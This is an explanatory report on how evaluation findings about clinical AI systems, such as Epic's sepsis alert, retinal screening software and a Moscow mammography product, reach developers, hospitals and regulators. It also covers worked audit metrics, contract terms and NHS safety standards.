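# How evaluation findings about clinical AI reach developers and clinicians, and whether they change practice

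## Who evaluates clinical AI and who can act on what they find

Clinical AI systems use trained models to predict, detect, triage (sort by urgency), draft or advise in patient care. Some warn of sepsis, some move urgent brain scans up a radiologist's list, and some look for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. In 2024, 71% of US acute care hospitals used predictive models in their electronic health records, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a survey report from the federal health information technology office (ASTP/ONC). Hospitals, universities, regulators and safety organisations test such systems and often find faults. An independent evaluation is a test by people who neither built nor sell the system. A finding is a result of such an evaluation that gives someone a reason to change the system or its use.

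In December 2022, the public Harris Health System in Houston switched on an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The alert was made by Epic, the company behind the system's health-record software. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) compared a year of alerts with the records of 145,885 visits to the system's two emergency departments. Patients had sepsis in 5,433 of those visits, and the alert appeared in 2,253 of them. Doctors did not necessarily overlook sepsis in the other 3,180, because the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if someone had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. But the alert gave doctors little help, since it was absent in most sepsis cases and came after the onset of sepsis in half of the rest.

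### What each party can change

Four parties could act on the Houston result, and each would do something different.

The developer, the company or institution that builds the system and can alter the model, has the most options. It can retrain the model on data from other patients, or recalibrate it by adjusting the scores or cut-offs to fit the risks that hospitals observe. It can also change the product's stated purpose, patient group or warnings, or withdraw it. Ostermayer and colleagues suspected that Epic had developed its sepsis model on a population unlike Houston's mostly Hispanic and Black patients, and Epic had also used a different definition of sepsis. Retraining could address both problems, but only if the developer agrees that they are problems.

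The deploying organisation is the hospital, clinic or health service that puts the system into use. It usually cannot alter the model, but it decides who sees the output and when. Harris Health used the alert threshold that Epic recommended, a score of 6. It could have lowered the threshold to catch more cases but with more false alarms, limited the alert to certain patients, or switched it off. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026), which is guidance for British hospitals, gives a hypothetical example of a hospital responding to a problem without changing the model. Software that moved abnormal head scans up the reporting list was not approved for children, and a child with a brain haemorrhage waited several hours. The department kept the software for adults and changed its list so that every child's head scan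 went to the top.

A clinician can override the software's output, by disregarding or correcting it, for one patient at a time. This works well against false alarms, but when an alert fails to appear there is no output to override, and the patient depends on the clinician's own judgement. That judgement can weaken when staff count on the software. In the college's hypothetical case, the radiographer noticed the child's abnormality but did not report it, assuming that the software would.

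Medical device regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the US and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the UK, can require a developer to correct or recall a product. These actions reach every hospital that uses the product, but regulators can take them only when the software legally counts as a medical device. They are also poorly suited to fixing a badly chosen threshold at one site.

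### The basic measures

Which remedy fits depends on what kind of fault the evaluation found, and a handful of measures describe most faults.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. In Houston it was 41.5% (2,253 of 5,433). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, and it was 96.5%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It was 31.4% (2,253 of 7,183), so doctors received about two false alarms for every true one.

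PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. Sepsis occurred in 3.7% of the Houston visits. If it had occurred in 1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would have been about 11%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that another hospital's PPV applies to its own patients, even if both use the same product.

The alert threshold is the score at which the system raises an alert. Lowering it raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the later version of Epic's model at four US health systems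 and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases still differed widely between sites, with 14 at one and 37 at another on the same scale from 0 to 100.

Shadow mode means running a system on live patient data without showing its output to clinicians. The Royal College of Radiologists describes its use for software that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Reviewers count the confirmed cases that the software flagged but the radiologist's report missed, then divide by the total number of confirmed cases. If the software alone caught 4 of 100 collapsed lungs, the potential gain would be 4%.

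Drift is a change in performance over time as patients, equipment, practice or software change. The college describes a breast screening site that installed a routine upgrade to its mammography software. A separate AI tool then flagged nearly half of examinations, three times its previous share. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, but not the AI tool itself. A new threshold for the upgraded software brought the rate back to normal.

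### Who the evaluators are

Academic groups can compare products, which a single hospital rarely manages. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million retinal photographs from an NHS screening programme in London (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, 2025). They marked the systems against human grades that the developers never saw. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Among patients with no visible disease, one system wrongly flagged 4.3% and another 61.4%.

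That study needed images from the NHS, funding from an NHS directorate and two charities, and the agreement of developers. The researchers invited 25 developers and gave them 15 months, and eight took part. Nobody learned how the other 17 would have performed, and a developer that expects a poor result has an obvious reason to decline.

Developers can also limit what a study reveals. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes a US test of seven retinal systems in which sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. The researchers left out the product names at the developers' request, so a clinic could learn that some products performed poorly but not whether it owned one of them. Cleland and colleagues want studies to admit only developers who agree to have their results published by name.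 Rudnicka and other members of the London team co-wrote the commentary, so they are partly arguing for their own method, but their objection to anonymous results is strong.

A national testing centre would provide this sort of comparison as a permanent service. It would hold patient data that no developer has trained on, test each new product or version on those data, and report the results to the health service buying the product. The London study comes close to that model for one disease. Such a centre would measure accuracy on stored data but would reveal little about what clinicians do with the output. It would need steady public funding and a rule or purchasing condition that gets developers to submit their products.

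Hospital teams can see the installed version, the local threshold, the alerts as they appeared and what happened to the patients, all of which outsiders cannot. They also need less from the developer. For *Beyond chronological age* (2026), a team at the university hospital in Dresden tested bone-age software on 1,516 of its own young patients, and the developer, Gleamer, took no part. But hospital teams do need staff time, data skills and managers who want to know the answer. In the ASTP/ONC survey, 82% of US hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated accuracy for at least some of their models, and 71% for all or most of them. These figures are self-reported, and small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local evaluation. Half of the hospitals also used models they had built in-house, for which the evaluator and the developer may be the same people.

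Safety organisations mostly examine hospitals rather than AI models. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026. Its standards cover governance, data management, bias, safety and performance monitoring, and staff training (HIT Consultant, 2026). Certification is voluntary, so the Joint Commission will assess only hospitals that apply, and careless hospitals will presumably be slow to apply.

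Regulators can demand the developer's technical files and receive incident reports from many sites. They seldom run a system on patients, so they depend on what developers and hospitals send them. Hospitals may learn little from regulators in return. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, regulators do not routinely publish a tool's intended use and target population, and one study could not establish whether 41% of radiology AI devices were suitable for children.

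### Before deployment, at intervals and continuously

The timing of an evaluation limits what it can find. Pre-deployment evaluation, which includes shadow mode, tests whether a system performs as expected before clinicians rely on it. It cannot catch faults that arise later, such as when a new scanner is introduced. A periodic audit compares a sample of outputs with the most reliable answer available, such as a pathology result or an expert's second reading. Continuous monitoring tracks indicators that are available quickly, such as the share of scans flagged or how often radiologists disagree with the software.

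Quick indicators show that something has changed, but not who is right. The college gives the example of a disagreement rate that rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. It says the hospital should then review the disputed cases and monitor more closely until it knows the cause. A surge in flags, like the one at the breast screening site, is visible almost at once. Missed cancers are much harder to spot because the hospital learns of them only when they appear later by another route.

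After a sale, the developer and the deploying organisation each have a duty to monitor the system, and the names of these duties are easy to confuse. Post-market surveillance is the developer's legal duty to watch how its device performs, which regulations made in 2024 strengthened in Great Britain. Post-deployment monitoring is the deploying organisation's own checks on the system in use, although one appendix of the college's guidance labels a hospital's own audit "post-market surveillance". A developer receives complaints from many customers but often lacks data on patients' outcomes or ethnicity, while a hospital has its own patients' records but can't see how the system performs elsewhere. The college therefore advises hospitals to ask suppliers whether they collect incidents from all sites and report them back to customers.

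*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 earlier reviews and found wide agreement that hospitals should monitor clinical AI, but little standard practice on how bad a result must be before someone acts, or what they should then do. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), by the same group, found only 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after the development stage, few of which covered live monitoring. Hospitals could act on monitoring more easily when they had tied it to a corrective step.

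### Why findings do not reach the right people by themselves

The people who find a fault in a clinical AI system seldom have authority over it. Academic groups can publish and advise, while a hospital team can persuade its managers but may first have to work out which ones to approach. In the ASTP/ONC survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Shared responsibility may bring more scrutiny, but it may also leave each committee waiting for another to switch off a faulty system.

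Evaluation reports go to committees, department heads and journals, while the nurse or doctor at the bedside sees only a pop-up. Model cards, short standard documents that state a system's purpose, tested population, performance and known limits, could give clinicians some of the missing information. US developers who supply predictive tools with certified health-record software must provide this kind of information, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The government has proposed dropping the requirement, and ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* presents the change as a way to cut burden and cost. Even with the requirement in place, the information goes to the customer, and someone there has to pass it on to clinicians.

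Developers may dispute the method, sometimes with reason. Ostermayer and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 41.5% over the whole hospital stay and 14.7% when they counted only sepsis within six hours of the alert. Under the stricter count, 1,703 flagged visits are false alarms even though the patients had sepsis at some point, and the PPV drops from 31.4% to 7.6%. The study could also have overstated the model's accuracy, because the alert was live and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as signs of sepsis.

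The unit of counting matters as much. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, Wong and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.90 when they evaluated the model once per hospital visit and 0.76 when they evaluated every prediction across the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports earlier AUROCs for the first version of Epic's model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so a developer and a critic can each cite a real study to support their position. Such disputes are less likely when evaluators state the definition of the disease, the time window and the unit of counting.

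Contracts can also prevent people from sharing findings. US rules bar developers of certified health-record software from restricting communication about matters such as usability (eCFR, *§ 170.403 Communications*). ONC's *Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that the rules target "gag clauses" in developers' contracts. The rules also protect the sharing of screenshots and video, but they do not apply to developers outside the certification programme.

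The main channels from a finding to someone who can act on it are these:

| Channel | Sender | Receiver | Compulsory? | What the receiver can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct report | Hospital team or academic group | Developer | No, unless a contract requires it | The model, its calibration or its label; withdrawal |
| Publication | Academic group, testing centre or hospital team | Developers, purchasers, regulators | No | The model; purchasing; local thresholds |
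| Adverse event report (a device harmed or could have harmed a patient) | Developer, hospital or clinician | Regulator or safety body | For developers of medical devices, yes; for others it varies by country | A regulator can require correction or recall |
| Post-market surveillance report | Developer | Regulator | Yes, for medical devices, in the form national law sets | Correction or recall |
| Internal audit or incident report | Hospital team or clinician | The deploying organisation's managers and committees | Local policy decides | Threshold, patient group, workflow; switching off |
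| Model card | Developer | Deploying organisation | In the US, yes for predictive tools in certified health-record software, with a proposal to end the duty | Purchasing, patient group, staff training |
| Certification review | Safety organisation | Deploying organisation | No | Governance, monitoring, staff training |
| Staff notice or training | Deploying organisation | Clinicians | Local policy decides | Their own reliance on the output, including when to override |

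## Reporting a finding directly to the developer

A hospital or research group that finds a fault in a clinical AI system can write to the developer, who is usually the only one able to retrain or recalibrate the model. The Royal College of Radiologists advises British departments to contact the supplier whenever an AI tool's performance changes. Engineers have to reproduce a fault before they can fix it, and a complaint that the software keeps missing collapsed lungs does not give them enough detail to do that.

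### What a usable report contains

| What to state | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Software version and installation date | Engineers can run the same version and check whether a later one already fixes the fault |
| Alert threshold | A badly chosen threshold and a weak model can cause the same complaint but need different repairs |
| Patient group | The patients may fall outside the group for which the developer tested the product |
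| Equipment | A new scanner or new image-processing software may have changed the images |
| Reference standard (the answer against which the auditors judged the output) | A radiologist's report, a second expert reading and a pathology result can each give a different error count |
| Counts as well as rates | A sensitivity of 80% could mean 4 of 5 patients or 400 of 500 |
| Example cases | Engineers can look for a pattern in the errors |
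| Severity | A missed diagnosis that delayed treatment should come before a nuisance alarm |
| Change requested | The developer can agree, refuse or offer something else, and the hospital can check later what happened |

British imaging departments should have a record of the software version. Since October 2024, regulations have required them to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The inventory gives the current version but only the year it was installed. A report to the developer needs the exact date, because if a fault starts in the week of an update, the update is a likely cause.

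An update can change a product's output substantially. The college describes a department that updated its software for measuring lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancerous, and then compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. This comparison cannot show which version is right, so a report to the developer would also need an expert's own measurements of some of the nodules.

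### A worked audit

The college's guidance includes a model audit of software that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. In the simple version, staff check whether each X-ray that the software flagged shows a pneumothorax. This gives the PPV but not the sensitivity, because nobody looks for cases that the software missed. In the in-depth version, staff search the radiologists' reports for mentions of pneumothorax, excluding phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compare the results with the software's output. An expert then settles any disagreements.

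Take an invented audit of 2,000 chest X-rays, in which an expert has reread every image:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 85 | 95 | 180 |
| AI did not flag | 15 | 1,805 | 1,820 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is 85 ÷ 100, or 85%. The developer can compare this with its own claims, but 100 cases leave a wide margin of error, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 77% and 91%. An advertised sensitivity of 90% would be consistent with this result. The 15 missed images may be more useful to the developer than the percentage. If most of them came from one X-ray machine, for example, the engineers could start by examining images from that machine.

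Specificity is 1,805 ÷ 1,900, or 95%, and PPV is 85 ÷ 180, or 47%. A developer might object that its own tests gave a PPV of 94%. Both figures could be right, because only 5% of these X-rays show pneumothorax, and the same software would reach 94% on a test collection in which half did. The developer also needs to know whether the hospital is more concerned about false alarms or missed cases, since a new threshold would probably reduce one but increase the other.

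The college also lists negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition. Here it is 1,805 ÷ 1,820, or 99%, but software that never flagged anyone would still score 95%.

In shadow mode, the college measures a potential gain that it calls the enhanced detection rate. Suppose the radiologists missed 8 of the 100 cases and the software caught 5 of those 8. The college's formula gives a rate of 5 ÷ 100, or 5%, but its accompanying text describes the rate as the proportion of missed cases that the AI could have flagged, which would be 5 ÷ 8, or 63%. The 5% indicates how much the department as a whole might gain, while the 63% indicates how well the software covers the radiologists' mistakes but rests on only eight patients. A hospital should send the developer the counts themselves, so that nobody can quote 63% as the gain for the whole department. The counts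 also show that the software raises 19 false alarms for each extra case.

All of these results depend on the choice of reference standard. If the auditors had treated the radiologists' original reports as the truth, and those reports contained no false positives, the five extra cases the software caught would count as false alarms. The software's sensitivity would be 80 ÷ 92, or 87%, and its PPV would fall to 44%.

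An expert review of the disagreements would correct those five. It would not find the other three cases that the radiologists missed, because the software missed them too and there was no disagreement to review. The audit would find only 97 cases and put sensitivity at 88%. Someone would have to reread the X-rays on which the software and the radiologist agreed, or follow up the patients, to find the last three. A report should therefore state which images the expert reread.

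### The Moscow mammography tests

Moscow's health department has made direct reporting to developers part of how it buys AI. Its Center for Diagnostics and Telemedicine has tested AI products for the city's shared archive of medical images since 2020, and had tested 52 by early 2025. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows one of these products, Celsus Mammography, which marks possible breast cancers and scores each breast from 0 to 1.

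The centre set a series of pass marks. A radiologist first ran the software on four mammography studies and checked it against published requirements for its functions and display. The software then had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.81 on a calibration set of 100 studies. Two expert radiologists had classed half of these studies as abnormal. The centre took 0.81 from the lower end of the confidence interval for radiologists' own performance. AUROC, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity could also each be no more than 10% below what the developer claimed. In live use, fewer than 10% of each month's studies could have a technical defect, meaning that the software returned nothing or analysed only some of the four images in a standard mammogram.

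The product failed its first two checks. It lacked a label saying that its output was for research only, and it marked suspicious areas in colour, which is hard to see on the monochrome monitors used for mammography. The developer corrected both faults after the centre reported them. On the calibration set, the software then had an AUROC of 0.73 and a sensitivity of 62%, against a claimed sensitivity of 72%. The centre sent the developer a report with recommendations. Over the next month, the developer enlarged the training data, changed how the software prepared images, added a component that judges image quality and replaced parts of the neural network. The new version had an AUROC of 0.81, exactly the pass mark, and the centre let it into clinical use.

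From March 2021 to December 2022, the developer received a technical and a clinical report at the end of every month. The technical reports covered about 600,000 studies from 112 facilities, which the centre had anonymised. For the clinical reports, an expert radiologist reviewed a random sample of 20 studies a month, rising to 80 in 2022. Radiologists who used the software could also click to agree or disagree with its output. Thirty-three of them gave 8,406 responses, agreeing in 79.2% of cases, and the centre also sent these responses to the developer.

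The developer released two more major versions during this period. One, in the ninth month, added a category for fibrocystic changes, which are benign, and a standard scale for grading findings, because radiologists had asked for features that suited their clinical work. The other, in the fifteenth month, used a new network design and more training data, and added further categories such as skin thickening. The centre tested each on the calibration set, and tested a fifth version before the city's compulsory health insurance began paying for AI readings in January 2023.

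| Test | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14.0 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.15.0 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.16.0 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.17.0 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.18.0 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

Average technical defects fell from 9.0% to 1.0%, and the expert's clinical score rose from 63.4 to 72.0 out of 100. Accuracy, the share of all studies that the software classified correctly, reached 89%. The starting accuracy is 77% in the paper's abstract but 73% in its detailed results. A sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 84% give 73% when the two groups are equal in size.

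### Did the reports improve the software?

Feedback almost certainly led to some of the changes. The developer removed the coloured marks after a tester objected to them, and it added categories that radiologists had requested. In both cases, the change matched a specific request.

The rise in AUROC is harder to attribute. With 50 abnormal and 50 normal studies, an AUROC of 0.81 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.90, so the product could easily have failed the test that admitted it to clinical use. Between the first two tests, sensitivity rose from 62% to 68%, which means the product detected three more abnormal mammograms. But the overall rise in AUROC, from 0.73 to 0.91, is unlikely to be due to chance.

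The centre used the same calibration set throughout, which made the versions easier to compare because none of them faced an easier set of patients. But the developer also received repeated feedback on the same mammograms and could have kept changes that happened to suit those images. This can happen without cheating, even if the developer never sees the images. The testers also chose the cut-off between normal and abnormal that gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity on those same studies, which tends to inflate both. The developer's claimed AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.89 between the third and fifth tests, which suggests that the later progress was not confined to the Moscow set, though these are the company's figures.

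The monthly monitoring has different problems. Vasilev and colleagues traced technical defects to badly configured mammography machines, technicians' settings and faults in the image archive, as well as to the developer's errors, so hospital staff may have caused some of the fall from 9% to 1%. The clinical score depended on one radiologist at a time. It dipped when a new reviewer took over in the fifteenth month, and the researchers attributed the dip to that change. But the developer released a major update in the same month, which could also have caused it.

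The study also had no comparison system. Companies that sell AI software update it anyway, so Celsus might have enlarged its training data without hearing from the centre. The developer did tell the researchers that outside testing had motivated improvements, but it hoped to sell to the city and so had a reason to speak well of the city's tests. Two of the paper's nine authors worked for Celsus. According to the paper, they took no part in designing the study or analysing its data, although one of them helped to write the first draft.

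The reports probably caused several specific repairs and made the first retraining happen sooner, but how much of the later gain in accuracy they caused is unknown. The centre could find out by giving some developers full reports and others only a pass or fail, then testing all their systems on mammograms that no developer had received feedback about. Even that would not show whether patients benefited, since the study did not record cancers detected, women recalled or cancers that appeared between screenings.

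Moscow was also a very large customer, an advantage most evaluators lack. A developer that ignored the first calibration report could not have sold to the city. The study is therefore better evidence that developers respond to reports backed by purchasing power than that they would respond to a letter from a single hospital.

### Questions for suppliers and contract terms

A single hospital has the most influence over a developer before it signs a contract. The college's guidance lists questions to ask suppliers, including several about what happens when the hospital finds a fault. These cover how the supplier investigates missed cases and false alarms that customers raise, whether users can report errors easily, whether the supplier will help with local audits, and whether it tests performance again after updating the software or when a hospital installs a new scanner. The college also suggests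 asking for the developer's plan for post-market surveillance, or a summary of it.

These questions only help if the hospital asks for particulars, because a supplier can truthfully answer a general question by saying that it takes all customer reports seriously. The hospital can ask for the name of the person who receives reports, the time allowed for a first reply, and an anonymised example of an earlier complaint and what the company did about it. It can then write the promised times into the contract.

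Many hospitals buy AI through a platform, a service that sends images to several companies' models and returns the results. The platform company may hold the usage records and error logs, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. A hospital that complains to the platform could wait weeks while the two companies work out which of them is at fault. The college therefore advises departments to ask who produces the monitoring data and how the platform passes information to the developer.

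The contract can also stop a hospital from sharing a finding with anyone but the developer. The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) named nondisclosure and confidentiality clauses among the barriers to gathering safety data on health software. The report predates nearly all AI products now on sale, so it is poor evidence of how common such clauses are today. The US ban on gag clauses covers only developers of certified health-record software, so a company that sells stand-alone imaging AI can still ask a hospital to keep its audit results confidential.

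A hospital that agreed to secrecy could not warn other trusts (NHS hospital organisations) that use the same tool. The college encourages departments to share audit findings across NHS networks, and it runs a registry through which they can find those trusts. The hospital would also give up the option of publishing, which may be the only pressure it can apply if the developer does nothing. A fair clause would let the hospital test the product and share the results with other customers, regulators and journals. It could give the developer a fixed period to comment first, and would still protect patient data and the company's source code.

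### Safety cases and hazard logs in England

England has a more formal route, through two safety standards for health software. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that developers must assess their products' risks under DCB0129, and organisations that adopt the products must do so under DCB0160. According to *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025), the developer prepares one safety case for its product, a body of evidence that it has dealt with the risks, and can reuse it for every customer. Each hospital then prepares its own, because the same product may carry different risks in a different department. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, must carry out the assessment.

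A safety case draws on a hazard log, a working document that lists the ways the system could harm a patient and what the organisation has done about each. Suppose 9 of the 15 missed cases in the invented audit came from X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine. The hospital would add this to its log, with the possible harm, an estimate of the risk and a precaution, such as having a radiologist read portable X-rays promptly whether or not the software flags them. It would also tell the developer, which should add the hazard to its own log and decide whether to retrain the model, change the instructions or restrict the product's use.

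A hospital can check what the developer already knows by requesting its safety case report. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* states that organisations deploying health software have the right to request this report, which includes any precautions that the developer has transferred to the customer. If one of these precautions is that staff must check every portable X-ray, and the hospital has never told them to, the fault is in the hospital's own procedures. The Service directs staff to the incident process that their organisation agreed under DCB0160 for faults that appear after a change to the software, such as a pattern of incorrect diagnoses.

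A hazard log can also be evidence that a finding had an effect. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, calls for logs with version control or timestamps so that updates are easy to track. If a hospital reports missed cases in March, and the developer adds that hazard in April and releases a new version in June, an outsider can trace the sequence. The dates would not prove that the report caused the update, but they would be better evidence than the developer's recollection.

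In practice, much of this paperwork does not exist, and no central body monitors compliance. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 204 replied. Of the digital tool deployments for which they obtained safety data, 17.3% had documented assurance under both standards and 70.1% had none. The survey covered all kinds of digital health technology, so the figures for AI alone may differ. A tool without these documents is not necessarily dangerous, but a hospital that never wrote a safety case may not have settled who should report a fault or to whom.

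Even a good report may help only the hospital trust that sent it. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 5* (2025), a critique by the consultancy Safehand, describes a supplier that accepts one trust's report of a serious defect, promises to fix it, and tells that trust how to reduce the risk in the meantime. Three other trusts use the same product and hear nothing. Safehand writes that this happens "all too frequently" but gives no figures. Developers of medical devices must send their customers safety notices, so the gap mainly affects software that device law doesn't cover.

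Safehand proposes requiring developers to notify every affected organisation promptly. The notice would describe the defect, the possible effect on patients, the level of risk, any workaround and the planned repair date. Safehand also objects to the requirement that organisations resolve incidents "in a timely manner", because a developer with a long list of bugs and requested features can interpret that phrase as it likes. Safehand would tie the deadline to the level of clinical risk. Both changes seem sensible, and the duty to notify would add little work, since the developer has already written the advice for the first customer.

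The standards may soon change. The current versions date from 2018, and according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created powers to impose such a duty on health bodies and IT suppliers, and the revised standards will probably use those powers. Focus groups in 2025 told NHS England that the standards lacked rules on AI governance and needed to be stronger on monitoring after installation. The closing date for the public consultation was 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

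### Feedback forms in language-model tools

Language-model assistants are harder to audit than a pneumothorax detector because they summarise records, answer questions and draft notes, and there may be no single right answer to compare their output with. Developers often put a feedback form next to each answer instead.

Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe a form of this kind at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The hospital built its own assistant around Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and connected it to patients' records. Clinicians can rate an answer, choose a reason such as "hallucination" (the model made something up) or "omission", and add a comment. The project team triages reports as they arrive and reviews them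 systematically at a monthly meeting. It prioritizes incorrect clinical reasoning and failures to retrieve information. The team also records which build of the model produced each answer. Before a new model reaches everyone, a group of physicians tries it in clinical work, and the team releases or rejects it based on their feedback.

The hospital both develops and deploys the assistant, so a user's report can reach the developer without leaving the organisation. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, one user remarked that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not to pathology. The team traced an omission of pathology results to the way the hospital indexed those records. A general complaint about poor summaries would have been much harder to trace.

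However, few clinicians used the form. During the pilot they rated 47 of 815 eligible answers, or 5.8%. After the hospital opened the assistant to all physicians, nurses and students, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations in about five months but left only 190 ratings, covering fewer than 1% of answers. The Moscow radiologists also clicked rarely, on about 1.4% of the studies the software processed. Neither set of ratings can show how often the software is wrong, because users choose what to rate and a busy clinician may correct an error without reporting it.

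Sorting reports by their rating would also miss some serious errors. One physician in Brussels gave a positive rating but commented that the assistant had confused the muscles a surgeon moved during an eye operation with the ones the surgeon shortened. Another gave a negative rating for a hallucination about palliative care, then added that the statement was true, although nobody had yet written it in the record. Someone has to read the comments and rank the errors by the harm they could cause.

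Omissions were the most common reason for a negative rating in the pilot, but they can be hard to notice. A physician who already knows the patient may notice that a summary leaves out a course of chemotherapy, but one who reads the summary instead of the record probably won't, and is also the most likely to act on it. Griot and colleagues suggest that hospitals review samples of conversations and use a second model to look for unsafe answers. Random samples would be especially useful because they include answers that nobody thought to question.

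### Faults in a general-purpose model

When a hospital builds on a general-purpose model, it first has to work out who is responsible for a fault it finds. The Brussels team could repair the index of pathology reports itself. The assistant also failed to recognise that one item in a bleeding-risk score referred to active bleeding. The cause of that error could be the hospital's instructions, the retrieved records or the model itself. The hospital can change the instructions and the retrieval, or switch to another model, but Alibaba would have to correct the model for everyone else.

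A report to the maker of such a model should give the exact model version and settings, the full instructions, and the documents the model received, with an invented patient in place of the real one. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the hospital should also state how many times it ran the test and how many answers were wrong. One wrong answer in 50 calls for a different response than 45 in 50. The hospital should also repeat the test without its own instructions and search tools, so the maker knows whether the fault remains.

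The fault may also affect products that the hospital has never heard of. Security researchers who find a flaw in widely used software often give its maker a fixed time to repair it before they publish, and hospitals could do the same. This works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can correct it for all customers at once. Alibaba could release a corrected version of Qwen3-235B, but because anyone can download the model, the company has no sure way of knowing which hospitals are still running the old one.

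## Publishing an evaluation and following the developer's response

A report sent to a developer may help only the hospital that wrote it. Any hospital that uses the product or is thinking of buying it can read a published evaluation, as can regulators and journalists, but none of them has to act on it. For example, independent teams have repeatedly tested Epic's sepsis model since 2021. Epic has responded publicly to several of them, and it released a new version in 2022.

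### The Michigan study

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in a patient's record a fixed weight and combines the weighted items into a risk score. Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters and told customers that its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. By June 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare.

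That month, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which they described as the first independent validation. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, had been asking how such products performed since becoming chair of his health system's machine learning committee, according to Healthcare Innovation. The team examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, but the researchers did not count alerts in its favour if they came after a clinician had intervened.

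The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). It detected 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and its PPV was 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis at any point in the stay. If they had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

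The researchers also examined how often the model would have alerted doctors to sepsis they had not already recognised. Of the 843 sepsis patients it identified, 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Fierce Healthcare quoted the researchers as writing that the model found "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". That wording is misleading because 183 is 7% of all sepsis cases, not of those that clinicians missed. Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the 1,709 cases the model missed still received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 that both the model and the doctors missed. The model therefore flagged roughly 21% of the patients whom doctors treated late, which is still a poor result but three times the 7% that many readers will have taken away.

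### The dispute over the threshold and the definition

Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold. The company told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses.

This objection is weak. The threshold was Michigan Medicine's own choice and was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63.

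Epic had a better argument about the 183 patients. It said that the model, if it had been running live, would probably have identified them when doctors might not have. But the model would have flagged about 38 hospitalisations for every one of these patients it identified. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work an alert creates and what staff do when they receive one, and the study tested neither.

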